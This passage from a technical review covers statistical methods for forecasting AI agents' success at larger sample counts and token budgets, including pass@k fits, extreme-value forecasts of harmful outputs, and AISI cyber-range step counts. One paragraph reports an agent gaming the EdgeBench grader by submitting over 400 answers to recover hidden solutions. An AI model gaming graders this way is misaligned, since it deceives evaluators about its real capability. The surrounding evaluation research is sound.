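$$\Pr(s) = \binom{n}{s}\frac{B(\alpha+s,\ \beta+n-s)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard integral. The evaluator finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely, then forecasts

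$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

A task with no successes needs no special treatment. A count of zero is consistent with many values of $p$, and the results on the other tasks help determine which are plausible.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 tasks, covering mathematics, programming contests and harmful requests. They fitted each estimator to a small part of the data and compared its forecasts for $k$ between 10 and 1,000 with the full records. In one comparison the estimators had 10,000 attempts in total, or about 80 per task. The beta-binomial forecasts, combined with extra sampling of hard tasks, were the most accurate across models and datasets. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth that of the alternatives.

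In a synthetic test with 64 tasks and an average of four attempts each, the typical error in pass@1,000 was about 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit and 17 for the binned one. The test favoured the beta-binomial fit because the tasks' success probabilities were spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and a uniform distribution is a case of the Beta distribution that the fit assumes. The test also had few very hard tasks, so the true pass@1,000 was about 99.9%.

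More recent tests used current types of reasoning benchmarks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted a mixture of up to four Beta distributions and tested it on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per task. They reported an average of the errors for two related measures, the mean of pass@1 through pass@60 and the probability that 60 runs all succeed, but didn't report errors for pass@60 itself.

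With five attempts per task, forecasts were off by an average of 4.8 and 6.6 percentage points on two collections of competition mathematics, and by 1.4 points on 3,600 graduate-level science questions. Using each task's observed success rate directly gave errors of 13 to 15 points. The science set had far more tasks, but its models and difficulty also differed. On a 30-task mathematics contest, the 95% confidence intervals contained the 80-attempt result for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the standard estimate whenever there are at least $k$ runs per task.

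### Spending more attempts on hard tasks

Easy tasks contribute little to a forecast at large $k$. Whether a task has a success probability of 25% or 75%, the agent will almost certainly solve it within 100 runs. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, and break ties in favour of the task with the fewest attempts.

They support this rule with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If the evaluator already knew each $p$, the number of attempts that minimised the variance would be proportional to

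$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)^{2k-1}}.$$

This is largest at $p=1/(2k)$. For a forecast of pass@1,000, the most useful tasks to repeat are those that the agent solves about once in 2,000 attempts. A real evaluator doesn't know which tasks these are and needs many attempts to distinguish them from impossible ones.

Kazdan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a benchmark on which half the tasks have $p=0.3$ and the other half are impossible, so pass@k can never exceed 50%. With the same number of attempts on every task, the forecast is too high because the fit treats some impossible tasks as merely hard. Extra attempts at the unsolved half correct this error much faster. The rule helps less when most tasks are hard, since it then spreads attempts almost evenly. On the real datasets, the rule's effect was difficult to separate from that of the beta-binomial fit.

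Even with the extra attempts, a single Beta distribution can't represent a group of tasks the model can never solve, so its forecast always approaches 100% as $k$ grows. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version with a separate share of tasks at $p=0$, which would suit a benchmark where the model lacks some necessary skill. For instance, none of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved any programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

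Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, propose a simpler procedure called Reset-and-Discard. The agent attempts every task once, the evaluator removes the tasks it solved, and the agent attempts the rest again in the next round. If $R_n$ tasks remain after $n$ rounds and difficulty follows a Beta distribution, then on average

$$\frac{R_n}{R_n-R_{n+1}} = \frac{n}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha}.$$

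The left side is the number of remaining tasks divided by the number solved in the next round. Plotted against $n$, it gives a straight line with slope $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent of the power law.

With 1,000 tasks from the Beta(0.2, 1.8) example, the agent would solve about 100 in the first round, 60 of the remaining 900 in the second and 42 of the remaining 840 in the third. The ratios of tasks attempted to tasks solved are 10, 15 and 20. They rise by 5 each round, so $\alpha$ is 1/5, or 0.2. Twenty rounds would take about 14,000 attempts, compared with 20,000 if the agent also repeated the tasks it had solved.

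Meir and colleagues tested the procedure on 164 programming problems with a small Llama model. Fifteen rounds gave an exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01, and measuring pass@k directly with up to 100 attempts per problem also gave 0.34. They couldn't estimate exponents for two stronger models, which solved nearly all the problems in the first few rounds, so the method needs a benchmark that stays hard for the model.

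On SWE-bench Lite, Reset-and-Discard solved the same number of bugs with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than retrying each bug until the agent fixed it. The difference is large partly because an agent that keeps retrying can use its whole budget on one nearly impossible bug.

### What the success counts leave open

The fitted distribution may be wrong for a new benchmark even if it worked well on past data. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) proved that, without an assumed distribution, $n$ runs per task determine pass@k only up to $k=n$, apart from special cases. Testing more tasks makes the estimates for $k \le n$ more precise but generally doesn't determine pass@k for $k > n$.

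Forecasting is difficult because a small number of runs may not distinguish between very hard tasks. With 16 runs per task, an agent would almost always score zero on both a task with $p=1/1{,}000$ and one with $p=1/10{,}000$. With 1,000 runs per task, it would have a 63% chance of solving the easier task at least once and a 10% chance of solving the harder one. Benchmarks with different mixtures of such tasks can produce exactly the same distribution of scores out of 16.

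Singh and Singh measured the resulting uncertainty using the 10,000-attempt records that Brown and colleagues published. The table gives their results as pass@1,000. Each range contains every value consistent with the distribution of success counts, assuming the evaluator has enough tasks to know that distribution exactly.

| Benchmark and model | pass@1,000 from the full records | Range from 16 runs per task | Range from 64 runs per task |
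|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5–99.997% | 96.8–96.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

Going from 16 to 64 runs per task almost removed the uncertainty on these four tests. More uncertainty would remain in real evaluations, because around 130 tasks are too few to determine the exact distribution of counts. Singh and Singh also give a cruder bound that accounts for the limited number of tasks. In simulations with 16 runs per task, it typically showed only that Llama-3-8B's pass@1,000 on MATH was above about 58%.

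How large the uncertainty looks also depends on whether the evaluator expresses it in percentage points or as a ratio. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the range from 16 runs is 7.5 percentage points wide, but the unsolved share at one end is over 2,600 times the share at the other. On the programming contests, the range is 27 points wide, but the ratio is 1.5. An evaluator forecasting a benchmark score would care more about the width in points, but the ratio may matter more if the test measures how often safeguards survive 1,000 attacks.

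Beta-binomial forecasts fitted to 64 runs per task overstated the unsolved share after 1,000 runs by 33% and 43% on the two MATH tests and by 6% on the programming contests. On grade-school mathematics, the forecast share was about 200 times too small, although this changed pass@1,000 by only 0.2 percentage points. One task, with a 0.13% chance of success per run, accounted for almost all the failures. The smooth distribution fitted the other tasks, which all had success rates above 20%, but missed this one.

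Singh and Singh recommend reporting three things separately: direct estimates up to $n$, the range that the counts allow beyond $n$, and any forecast that depends on a chosen distribution. An evaluator forecasting to 1,000 runs could also check the method by running a few tasks much longer, or by holding out part of the data and predicting it.

### Forecasting the most successful of many prompts

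Repeated attempts can use different prompts. An attacker may send thousands of them, and a deployed model receives far more requests than any test set contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a given harmful output, then predicts how high that probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

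Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. They convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should be roughly a straight line:

$$\log \Pr(\text{score}>\psi) \approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. With 1,000 test prompts, those ten range from roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the extended line predicts the score that only one prompt in 90,000 would exceed.

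Jones and colleagues used an extreme-value method on test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to produce a harmful answer. The prompts asked Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were much further off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

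In most of these tests, the researchers chose a specific harmful sentence and computed its probability directly from the model, so they could measure tiny probabilities without waiting for the model to produce it. Agent evaluations lack this shortcut because an agent can fix a bug in countless ways, so the evaluator has to estimate its success rate from complete runs. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities from 100 or 500 sampled answers per prompt. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

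The method also differs from a pass@k forecast because it extrapolates from the prompts most likely to succeed, while pass@k at large $k$ depends on the tasks the agent is least likely to solve. It can help predict whether any of 90,000 different attacks will work, but not how many benchmark tasks an agent will solve in 1,000 attempts at each.

### Recognising the correct answer

pass@k measures usable performance only when something can pick out the correct answer, such as a proof checker or a reliable set of software tests.

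Brown and colleagues measured the gap on MATH between generating a correct answer and selecting it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct answer (pass@k) rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They also chose one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a separate model that scored the answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Most of the rise in pass@k comes from rare correct answers, and a majority vote can't pick out an answer that appears once in 1,000 samples.

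Automatic checks can be wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that could give different results for the same solution. They also found that tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of the 122 programming contest problems they examined. More attempts also make it more likely that at least one wrong answer will pass. If the agent can't solve a task but each run has a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the tests, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of recording at least one success. The results then look like those from a very hard task that the agent occasionally solves, so checking errors have the greatest effect at the low end of the success-rate distribution, which determines the forecast.

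For some risks, a successful run does harm even if nobody recognises it, as when an agent deletes a company's data in one of 1,000 runs. For these risks, the evaluator needs the probability of at least one such run, without adjusting for the difficulty of picking out an answer.

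## Forecasting from runs stopped early

A pass@k forecast covers only additional runs with the same limit, so it can't show what an agent would achieve in one longer run.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks with 12 hours per task, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour runs, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the best of the six separate runs averaged 36.1. A perfect forecast of the best-of-six average would therefore have underestimated the continuous-run average by about 7 points.

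To forecast a long run, the evaluator has to use how early the short runs succeed and how many of them reach the cap.

### The AISI and Irregular study

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their own private cybersecurity tasks. AISI capped runs at 50 million tokens, and Irregular capped them at 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction.

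The average success rate on AISI's tasks was roughly log-linear in the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models kept improving at high budgets, while older ones gained less. Models solved 8% of the tasks only between 10 million and 50 million tokens, but this is a share of tasks, not runs, so the average success rate may have risen by more or less than 8 points over that range.

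As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. On a log-linear curve, that is a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the budget, or about 18 per tenfold increase. The line reaches zero at about 1 million tokens. An evaluator who capped runs there would see few successes, if any, and could not estimate the slope needed to forecast performance at larger budgets.

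If the same line continued upwards, going from 30% to 60% would take about 48 times as many tokens, or 2.4 billion per run. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes the general point that steady gains on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis require exponentially more compute. Repeated sampling often produces log-linear curves too, so the shape alone doesn't show that an agent is using its extra tokens intelligently.

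AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that the curves and their plateaus could shift with more data. It also couldn't determine how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model.

In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, doubling a cap of 2.5 million tokens brought almost no benefit in tests that also included hacking tasks. One model regularly used up its budget on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, while another passed 50% on Intercode, another set, with only 125,000 tokens. The caps and models differed from AISI's, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but an evaluator can't assume a log-linear rise just because the tasks involve hacking.

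### Why an average can rise in a straight line

For repeated short runs, Schaeffer and colleagues explained the shape of the average curve by how success probabilities vary between tasks. For longer runs, the corresponding quantity is how many tokens each task requires. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent always solves task $i$ once it has spent $R_i$ tokens. The score at budget $B$ is then the share of tasks with a requirement of $B$ or less:

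$$S(B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(R_i\le B).$$

Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises the score by the share of tasks that need a budget in that range. The curve is log-linear if every tenfold range contains the same share of tasks. Token requirements vary so widely partly because tasks differ in size, and Redwood Research points out that larger tasks use more compute.

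Suppose the number of tokens the agent needs to solve each task in a benchmark ranges evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100,000 to 1 billion. That range covers four tenfold steps, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds 25 percentage points to the score. Now suppose a second benchmark has the same requirements up to 30 million tokens, but the agent can't solve any of the remaining tasks at any budget.

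| Budget per run | Score if requirements continue to 1 billion | Score if they end at 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0% | 0% |
| 1 million | 25% | 25% |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% |
| 30 million | 62% | 62% |
| 100 million | 75% | 62% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 62% |

The two benchmarks have identical expected results with any cap up to 30 million tokens. At 1 billion tokens, a straight-line forecast would be right for the first benchmark but 38 points too high for the second. The evaluator couldn't tell which benchmark they had by running more tests below 30 million.

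A straight stretch can also be the middle of an S-shaped curve. *EdgeBench* fitted its average scores with

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half of that, and $\beta$ controls its steepness. If the ceiling is 100%, the curve stays within one percentage point of a straight line on a logarithmic axis all the way from 25% to 75%. An evaluator with data from only that stretch couldn't tell that the curve was about to bend.

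EdgeBench derives this shape from a model in which completing one part of a task helps the agent complete others. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again near the end because little of the task remains. The average over many tasks has the same shape if the tasks reach their halfway points at similar times. The more those times vary, the more stretched out the average curve becomes, until it is nearly straight, as in the table above.

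The slope also differs greatly between benchmarks. The table shows the gains McFadyen and colleagues reported beyond the usual budgets, each divided by the number of tenfold increases in budget it covers so that they can be compared.

| Benchmark | Budget range (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1–10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3–10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 ± 7.2 |
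| HLE | 64,000–5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 ± 5.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16–30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 ± 1.1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000–10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |

TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points came from increasing the budget by only 37%, so its small size isn't good evidence of a plateau. If the curve kept rising at that rate, a further tenfold increase in budget would add about 9 points.

McFadyen and colleagues' own test for a plateau compares the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

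$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{S(\text{cap})-S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

A curve counts as flattened if $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase. All ten models were above this threshold on the capture-the-flag tasks, but the threshold is low. With 355 runs per model, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to pass it. The test can show that a curve is still rising slightly, but not that it will keep rising at its earlier rate.

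### Curves for single tasks

A real agent doesn't need exactly the same number of tokens each time it solves a task, and some of its runs may never succeed. Let $r_i$ be the share of runs on task $i$ that would succeed with an unlimited budget, and let $F_i(B)$ be the share of those that succeed by budget $B$. The benchmark's score is then

$$S(B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,F_i(B).$$

Jorgensen and colleagues argue that evaluators should analyse these individual curves as well as their average. Because a task's token requirement varies so little between runs, its curve is roughly S-shaped, staying near zero and then rising over a fairly small range of budgets. The average is smooth because it combines many such curves that rise at different budgets.

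Independent retries produce much more variation. If each short run has the same small chance of success, the total spending before the first success follows approximately an exponential distribution. The ratio of its 90th percentile to its 10th is

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1/0.9)}\approx 22.$$

An unlucky evaluator may therefore spend 22 times as much as a lucky one on the same task. A long run varies less because it consists of many steps, and slow steps partly cancel out quick ones. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses a related model in which a long task consists of $n$ steps, all necessary for success. Suppose the agent must complete the steps in order, and the number of tokens needed for each step follows the same exponential distribution.

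| Number of steps | 90th percentile of total tokens divided by the 10th |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

This variation determines whether short runs are informative. If the evaluator caps runs at a tenth of the median requirement, the agent completes a one-step task about 7% of the time. It almost never completes a 25-step task, so thousands of short runs on that task would give the same result as runs on a task the agent can't do.

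Jorgensen and colleagues motivate their S-shaped approximation with a random-walk model. In a simple version, the agent starts 100 steps from the solution, and each turn takes it either one step forward or one step back. If 75% of turns go forward, the agent finishes after an average of 200 turns, and about 95% of runs take between 150 and 250 turns. If 51% go forward, the average rises to 5,000 turns. If 49% go forward, the agent has about a 2% chance of ever finishing.

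A slightly better model could therefore go from almost never solving a task to always solving it eventually. This may be one reason why Jorgensen and colleagues also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

OpenAI (2026) measured how success on a single, very hard task depends on the amount of compute used. In May 2026, it announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number grows barely faster than $n$, but the model proved that some arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\delta>0$ and infinitely many values of $n$.

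After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute. METR cites the resulting plot as an example of a curve showing the probability of success on a single problem. Any rise in such a curve must come from a better chance of solving that problem, since there are no other tasks for the agent to solve.

OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems and made this plot for one that the model had already solved. The plot therefore can't show how to predict from small-budget runs which unsolved problems the model would solve with more compute. An evaluator who had seen only failures at small budgets could not have distinguished this problem from one that the model would never solve.

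When success is already common, METR suggests measuring reliability with $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it removes 90% of the failures and increases this measure from 2 to 3.

### Fitting a curve to censored runs

To fit a curve to runs with a cap, the evaluator needs to use the failures as well as the successes. Suppose a share $r$ of runs would eventually succeed, and let $f(t)$ be the probability density of the number of tokens they need. A success after $t$ tokens then contributes $r f(t)$ to the likelihood, which measures how well the model explains the data. A run that reaches the cap $C$ without success contributes $1-rF(C)$, the probability of no success by then. With $m$ such runs, the likelihood is

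$$L=\left[\prod_{i\in\text{successes}}r\,f(t_i)\right]\bigl[1-rF(C)\bigr]^m.$$

In the earlier ten-run example, three runs succeeded after 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 million tokens, and seven reached a cap of 1 million. The table shows the best fits of a normal distribution to the logarithm of the tokens needed, assuming either that every run would eventually succeed or that only 40% would.

| | Score at 1 million tokens | Score at 10 million | Score at 50 million |
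|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with $r=100\%$ | 30% | 91% | nearly 100% |
| Fit with $r=40\%$ | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Actual result | 30% | 50% | 60% |

The first fit's likelihood is only about 4% higher than the second's, so the ten short runs give almost no reason to prefer one fit over the other. The two fits' forecasts for 50 million tokens differ by 60 points, and both are badly wrong.

A Bayesian fit combines the short runs with outside information. The evaluator starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, perhaps based on older models' full runs, and updates it using the new results. If older models eventually succeeded on about 60% of similar runs, the fit would give more weight to forecasts near 60%. With so few runs, though, the forecast would depend mostly on the starting distribution, and it would probably be too low for a new model that could solve many more tasks.

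Jorgensen and colleagues found that Bayesian fits to 20 runs censored at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive model generations. It is unclear from their abstract whether the 20 runs are a total or a number per task, which makes a large difference to how much the method saves.

| Design | Number of runs | Maximum tokens | Share of the full evaluation's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation (5 long runs on each of 107 tasks) | 535 | 26.75 billion | 100% |
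| 20 short runs on each of 107 tasks | 2,140 | 2.14 billion | 8% |
| 20 short runs in total | 20 | 20 million | 0.07% |

At AISI's average of around $10 per run, the full evaluation would cost about $5,000. Twenty runs of 1 million tokens would probably cost less than $30.

Even the design that uses the fewest tokens might be enough to tell two generations apart, because newer models tend to begin succeeding at lower budgets. Predicting the score at 50 million tokens is harder. Suppose one model scores 30% at 1 million tokens and gains 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, while another scores 20% and gains 25 points. Short runs can correctly show that the models differ and that the first does better at 1 million tokens, but at 50 million the second would lead, 62% to 47%.

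A short run also provides information beyond whether and when it succeeded. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains two classifiers to predict success and failure from an agent's behaviour, the text it produces and comparisons with a reference solution. It stops a run as soon as either classifier is confident enough. On three agent benchmarks, stopping early removed 13% to 26% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. The agents' measured success rates changed by one to two percentage points on average.

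These classifiers predict how a run would end under the benchmark's usual limit, not what would happen with ten times the budget. The runs they stop also can't be treated as censored in a fit, because no fixed cap ended them. Similar classifiers might help with high-budget forecasts if the evaluator trained them on long runs and tested them on a new model. But the modest savings suggest that many outcomes aren't clear until fairly late in a run.

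### Testing forecasts on finished runs

An evaluator who already has long runs from several models can check whether a forecasting method would have worked on them. This kind of test, called a backtest, has four steps:

1. Cut each long run off at the cheap budget, and treat any later success as censored.
2. Fit the method using only this shortened record.
3. Forecast the scores at larger budgets, with uncertainty ranges, and compare them with the actual scores.
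4. Repeat the test for several models, including some that are newer than any used to design the method.

The evaluator should choose the type of curve before looking at the high-budget results. The backtest should extend the curve by as large a factor as the real forecast will. Successfully predicting performance at 2 million tokens from results up to 1 million gives little reason to trust a forecast for 50 million.

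*EdgeBench* includes a backtest of this kind, measured in hours instead of tokens. Five models each made three 12-hour runs on the benchmark's 134 tasks, which cover science, software, mathematics, optimisation, office work and games. The researchers fitted their S-shaped curve to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average scores and forecast the rest. The typical error (root mean square) was below 1 point for every model.

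This is encouraging, but 12 hours is less than twice 6.5, and scores didn't change much in between. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 48.1 points after six hours and ended at 51.3. A much simpler method, drawing a straight line on a logarithmic axis through EdgeBench's published scores at four and six hours, predicts the 12-hour scores to within 1.5 points for all five models. An accurate forecast over such a short distance is therefore weak evidence that the S-shaped curve is right.

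Using only the scores at two and four hours makes the test harder, since the line must extend to three times the later budget.

| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 4 hours | Straight-line forecast for 12 hours | Actual score at 12 hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 56.3 | 51.3 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 50.5 | 48.4 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 | 39.3 | +1.5 |
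| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 33.1 | 31.0 | +2.1 |

The line was too high for four of the five models, and the error was largest for the best one. An evaluator could subtract the average error of about 2 points from the next forecast, but the same correction would have left the forecast for Opus 4.8 almost 3 points too high. If a sixth model were drawn at random from the same population as these five, it would have a one-in-six chance of having the largest error. A new generation of models may differ from earlier ones in ways that make a large error more likely.

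When *EdgeBench* fitted curves to complete records of 12, 28 and 72 hours, the S-shaped curve had a typical error of 0.39 points, compared with 0.72 for a straight line. Part of that advantage comes from the curve having three adjustable parameters, while the line has two. Three other S-shaped formulas had errors between 0.398 and 0.404, so there is little basis for choosing among them. Formulas with such similar errors can still diverge when the evaluator extends them to much larger budgets.

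EdgeBench also reports that its curves explain at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's 12-hour average scores. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can never fall and many smooth rising curves would fit almost as well. Comparing the curves' errors on later data with those of a simple method is more informative.

Average scores across tasks are much easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks. On one EdgeBench task, an agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, but in uneven jumps, and only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the score by at least 0.1 points. The fitted curves became steadily more accurate as EdgeBench averaged over more tasks. An evaluator forecasting performance on a single dangerous task can't count on the same accuracy.

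*Think More or Read More?* (2026) uses two other checks on a smaller scale. It fits an S-shaped curve to accuracy at different limits on a model's thinking tokens, then estimates the uncertainty in the curve's ceiling by randomly resampling the results and refitting the curve 500 times. It also reports a leave-one-out error, found by removing one budget at a time and predicting its score from the others. Most of the removed scores have neighbours on both sides, so this mainly tests how well the curve fills gaps. Testing a high-budget forecast requires removing all the high-budget scores at once.

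Long runs can also go wrong in ways that short runs don't reveal. GPT-5.4's later EdgeBench scores diverged from their forecast, and the researchers suggest this was partly because the model's service was interrupted after about six hours. While developing the benchmark, they found agents exploiting the grading. One agent submitted more than 400 answers to a fluid-dynamics task and used the reported errors to work out the hidden solutions. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best answer based on a physical model scored 0.165. The researchers revised or removed such tasks, but an evaluator who missed the problem would have mistaken the late rise in score for an improvement in the agent's physical modeling.

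### How errors grow with distance

Small errors in cheap scores become larger when the evaluator extends a line through them. Suppose the evaluator measures scores $y_1$ at 0.3 million tokens and $y_2$ at 3 million, and wants to forecast the score at 300 million. The two measurements are one tenfold step apart, and the target is two more steps away. A log-linear forecast is therefore

$$\hat y=y_2+2(y_2-y_1)=3y_2-2y_1.$$

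If each score has an independent standard error of 3 percentage points, the standard error of the forecast is

$$\sqrt{(3\times3)^2+(2\times3)^2}=3\sqrt{13}\approx 10.8\text{ points}.$$

A 95% interval would extend about 21 points in each direction, so a 60% forecast would be compatible with anything from 39% to 81%. The error would be 6.7 points at 30 million tokens and 15 points at 3 billion. Halving the error would take four times as many short runs.

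If both scores come from the same runs, their errors partly cancel in the forecast. Suppose 275 independent runs have a true success rate of 20% by 0.3 million tokens and 45% by 3 million. The forecast's standard error is then about 7.5 percentage points, compared with 10.2 if each score came from a separate set of 275 runs. An evaluator can account for this automatically by resampling whole runs and repeating the forecast each time.

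Measuring over a wider range of budgets also reduces the forecast error. With scores at 0.03 million and 3 million tokens, each again with an independent standard error of 3 points, the forecast at 300 million would have a standard error of 6.7 points instead of 10.8. This works only if the line extends down to 0.03 million tokens. If the agent solves nothing at that budget, the first score lies on the flat part of the curve and makes the estimated slope too low.

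None of these figures include uncertainty about the curve's shape. In the example where token requirements end at 30 million, the true scores at 0.3 and 3 million tokens are 12% and 37%. A straight line through them predicts 87% at 300 million, but the true score is 62%. This 25-point error occurs even without sampling noise, so more short runs would make the forecast more precise without correcting it.

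The evaluator can check the shape directly by giving some of the censored runs a larger budget. *Agent in a Bottle* repeated the 21 runs that had used up their budget and let the agents go past it. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs had produced results below the range for the underlying model when it did the work directly. After the longer runs replaced the 21 capped ones, 47 did.

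## Tasks that cheap runs never complete

If every cheap run at a task fails, the score curve is flat at zero, and the evaluator can't extrapolate from it to larger budgets. The evaluator needs a finer measure than success or failure, such as how many steps the agent completed, how often it passes each stage when started there, how much help it needs, or a score that can improve by small amounts. Cheap runs can provide all of these, but the evaluator still has to work out what they imply about finishing the task.

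### Steps completed on a simulated network

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it, and records how many steps an agent completes. No model that AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model's success rate at 10 million tokens is zero, although some models complete many more steps than others.

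In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the average number of steps completed kept rising with the budget up to the cap of 100 million tokens per run, and AISI expects it would rise further beyond that. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and was the first model to finish the task, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

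The average of 22 hides two very different groups of runs. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18:

$$\frac{10\times22-3\times32}{7}\approx 18.$$

Those seven runs got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6's average. An evaluator who saw only those runs would have concluded that Mythos Preview was slightly better than Opus 4.6, and would have had no evidence that it could finish the task.

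In general, an average of $m$ steps out of $K$ is compatible with any completion rate $c$ in the range

$$\max(0,\;m-K+1)\;\le\; c\;\le\; \frac{m}{K}.$$

An agent that averages 16 steps out of 32 might always stop halfway, or it might finish half the time and otherwise fail at the first step. Its completion rate could be anything from 0% to 50%. A rate of 0% remains possible until the average passes 31 steps.

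Extrapolating the average number of completed steps to larger budgets has a similar problem, because some steps are harder than others. Suppose an agent averages 16 steps at 100 million tokens and gains 6 more for each tenfold increase in budget. If that trend continued, the agent would average 32 steps at about 46 billion tokens. But if one difficult step is blocking the agent, it might finish soon after passing that step, or it might never pass it.

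When a model gets stuck partway through a task, the run reveals little about how it would do on the rest. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems, but Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary office computing. Its runs therefore couldn't be used to predict how it would do in the industrial sections, and AISI noted that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

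Even a complete record of steps may not show why an agent stopped. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that AISI's tests can't distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to keep planning through a long attack. A larger budget might help with one of these problems but not the other. The evaluator can at least check whether each run was still completing new steps shortly before the cap. If several runs with different budgets all stop at the same step, a larger budget seems less likely to help.

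### Multiplying the success rates of each stage

If an agent stalls partway through a task, an evaluator can start it beyond that point to see what it could do on the rest. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this milestone method in 2024, as part of a sequence of fallbacks for tasks that agents almost never complete. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains the methods and tests two of them.

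The evaluator divides the task into $n$ milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each one, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already passed all the earlier ones, and measures how often it passes the next. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product

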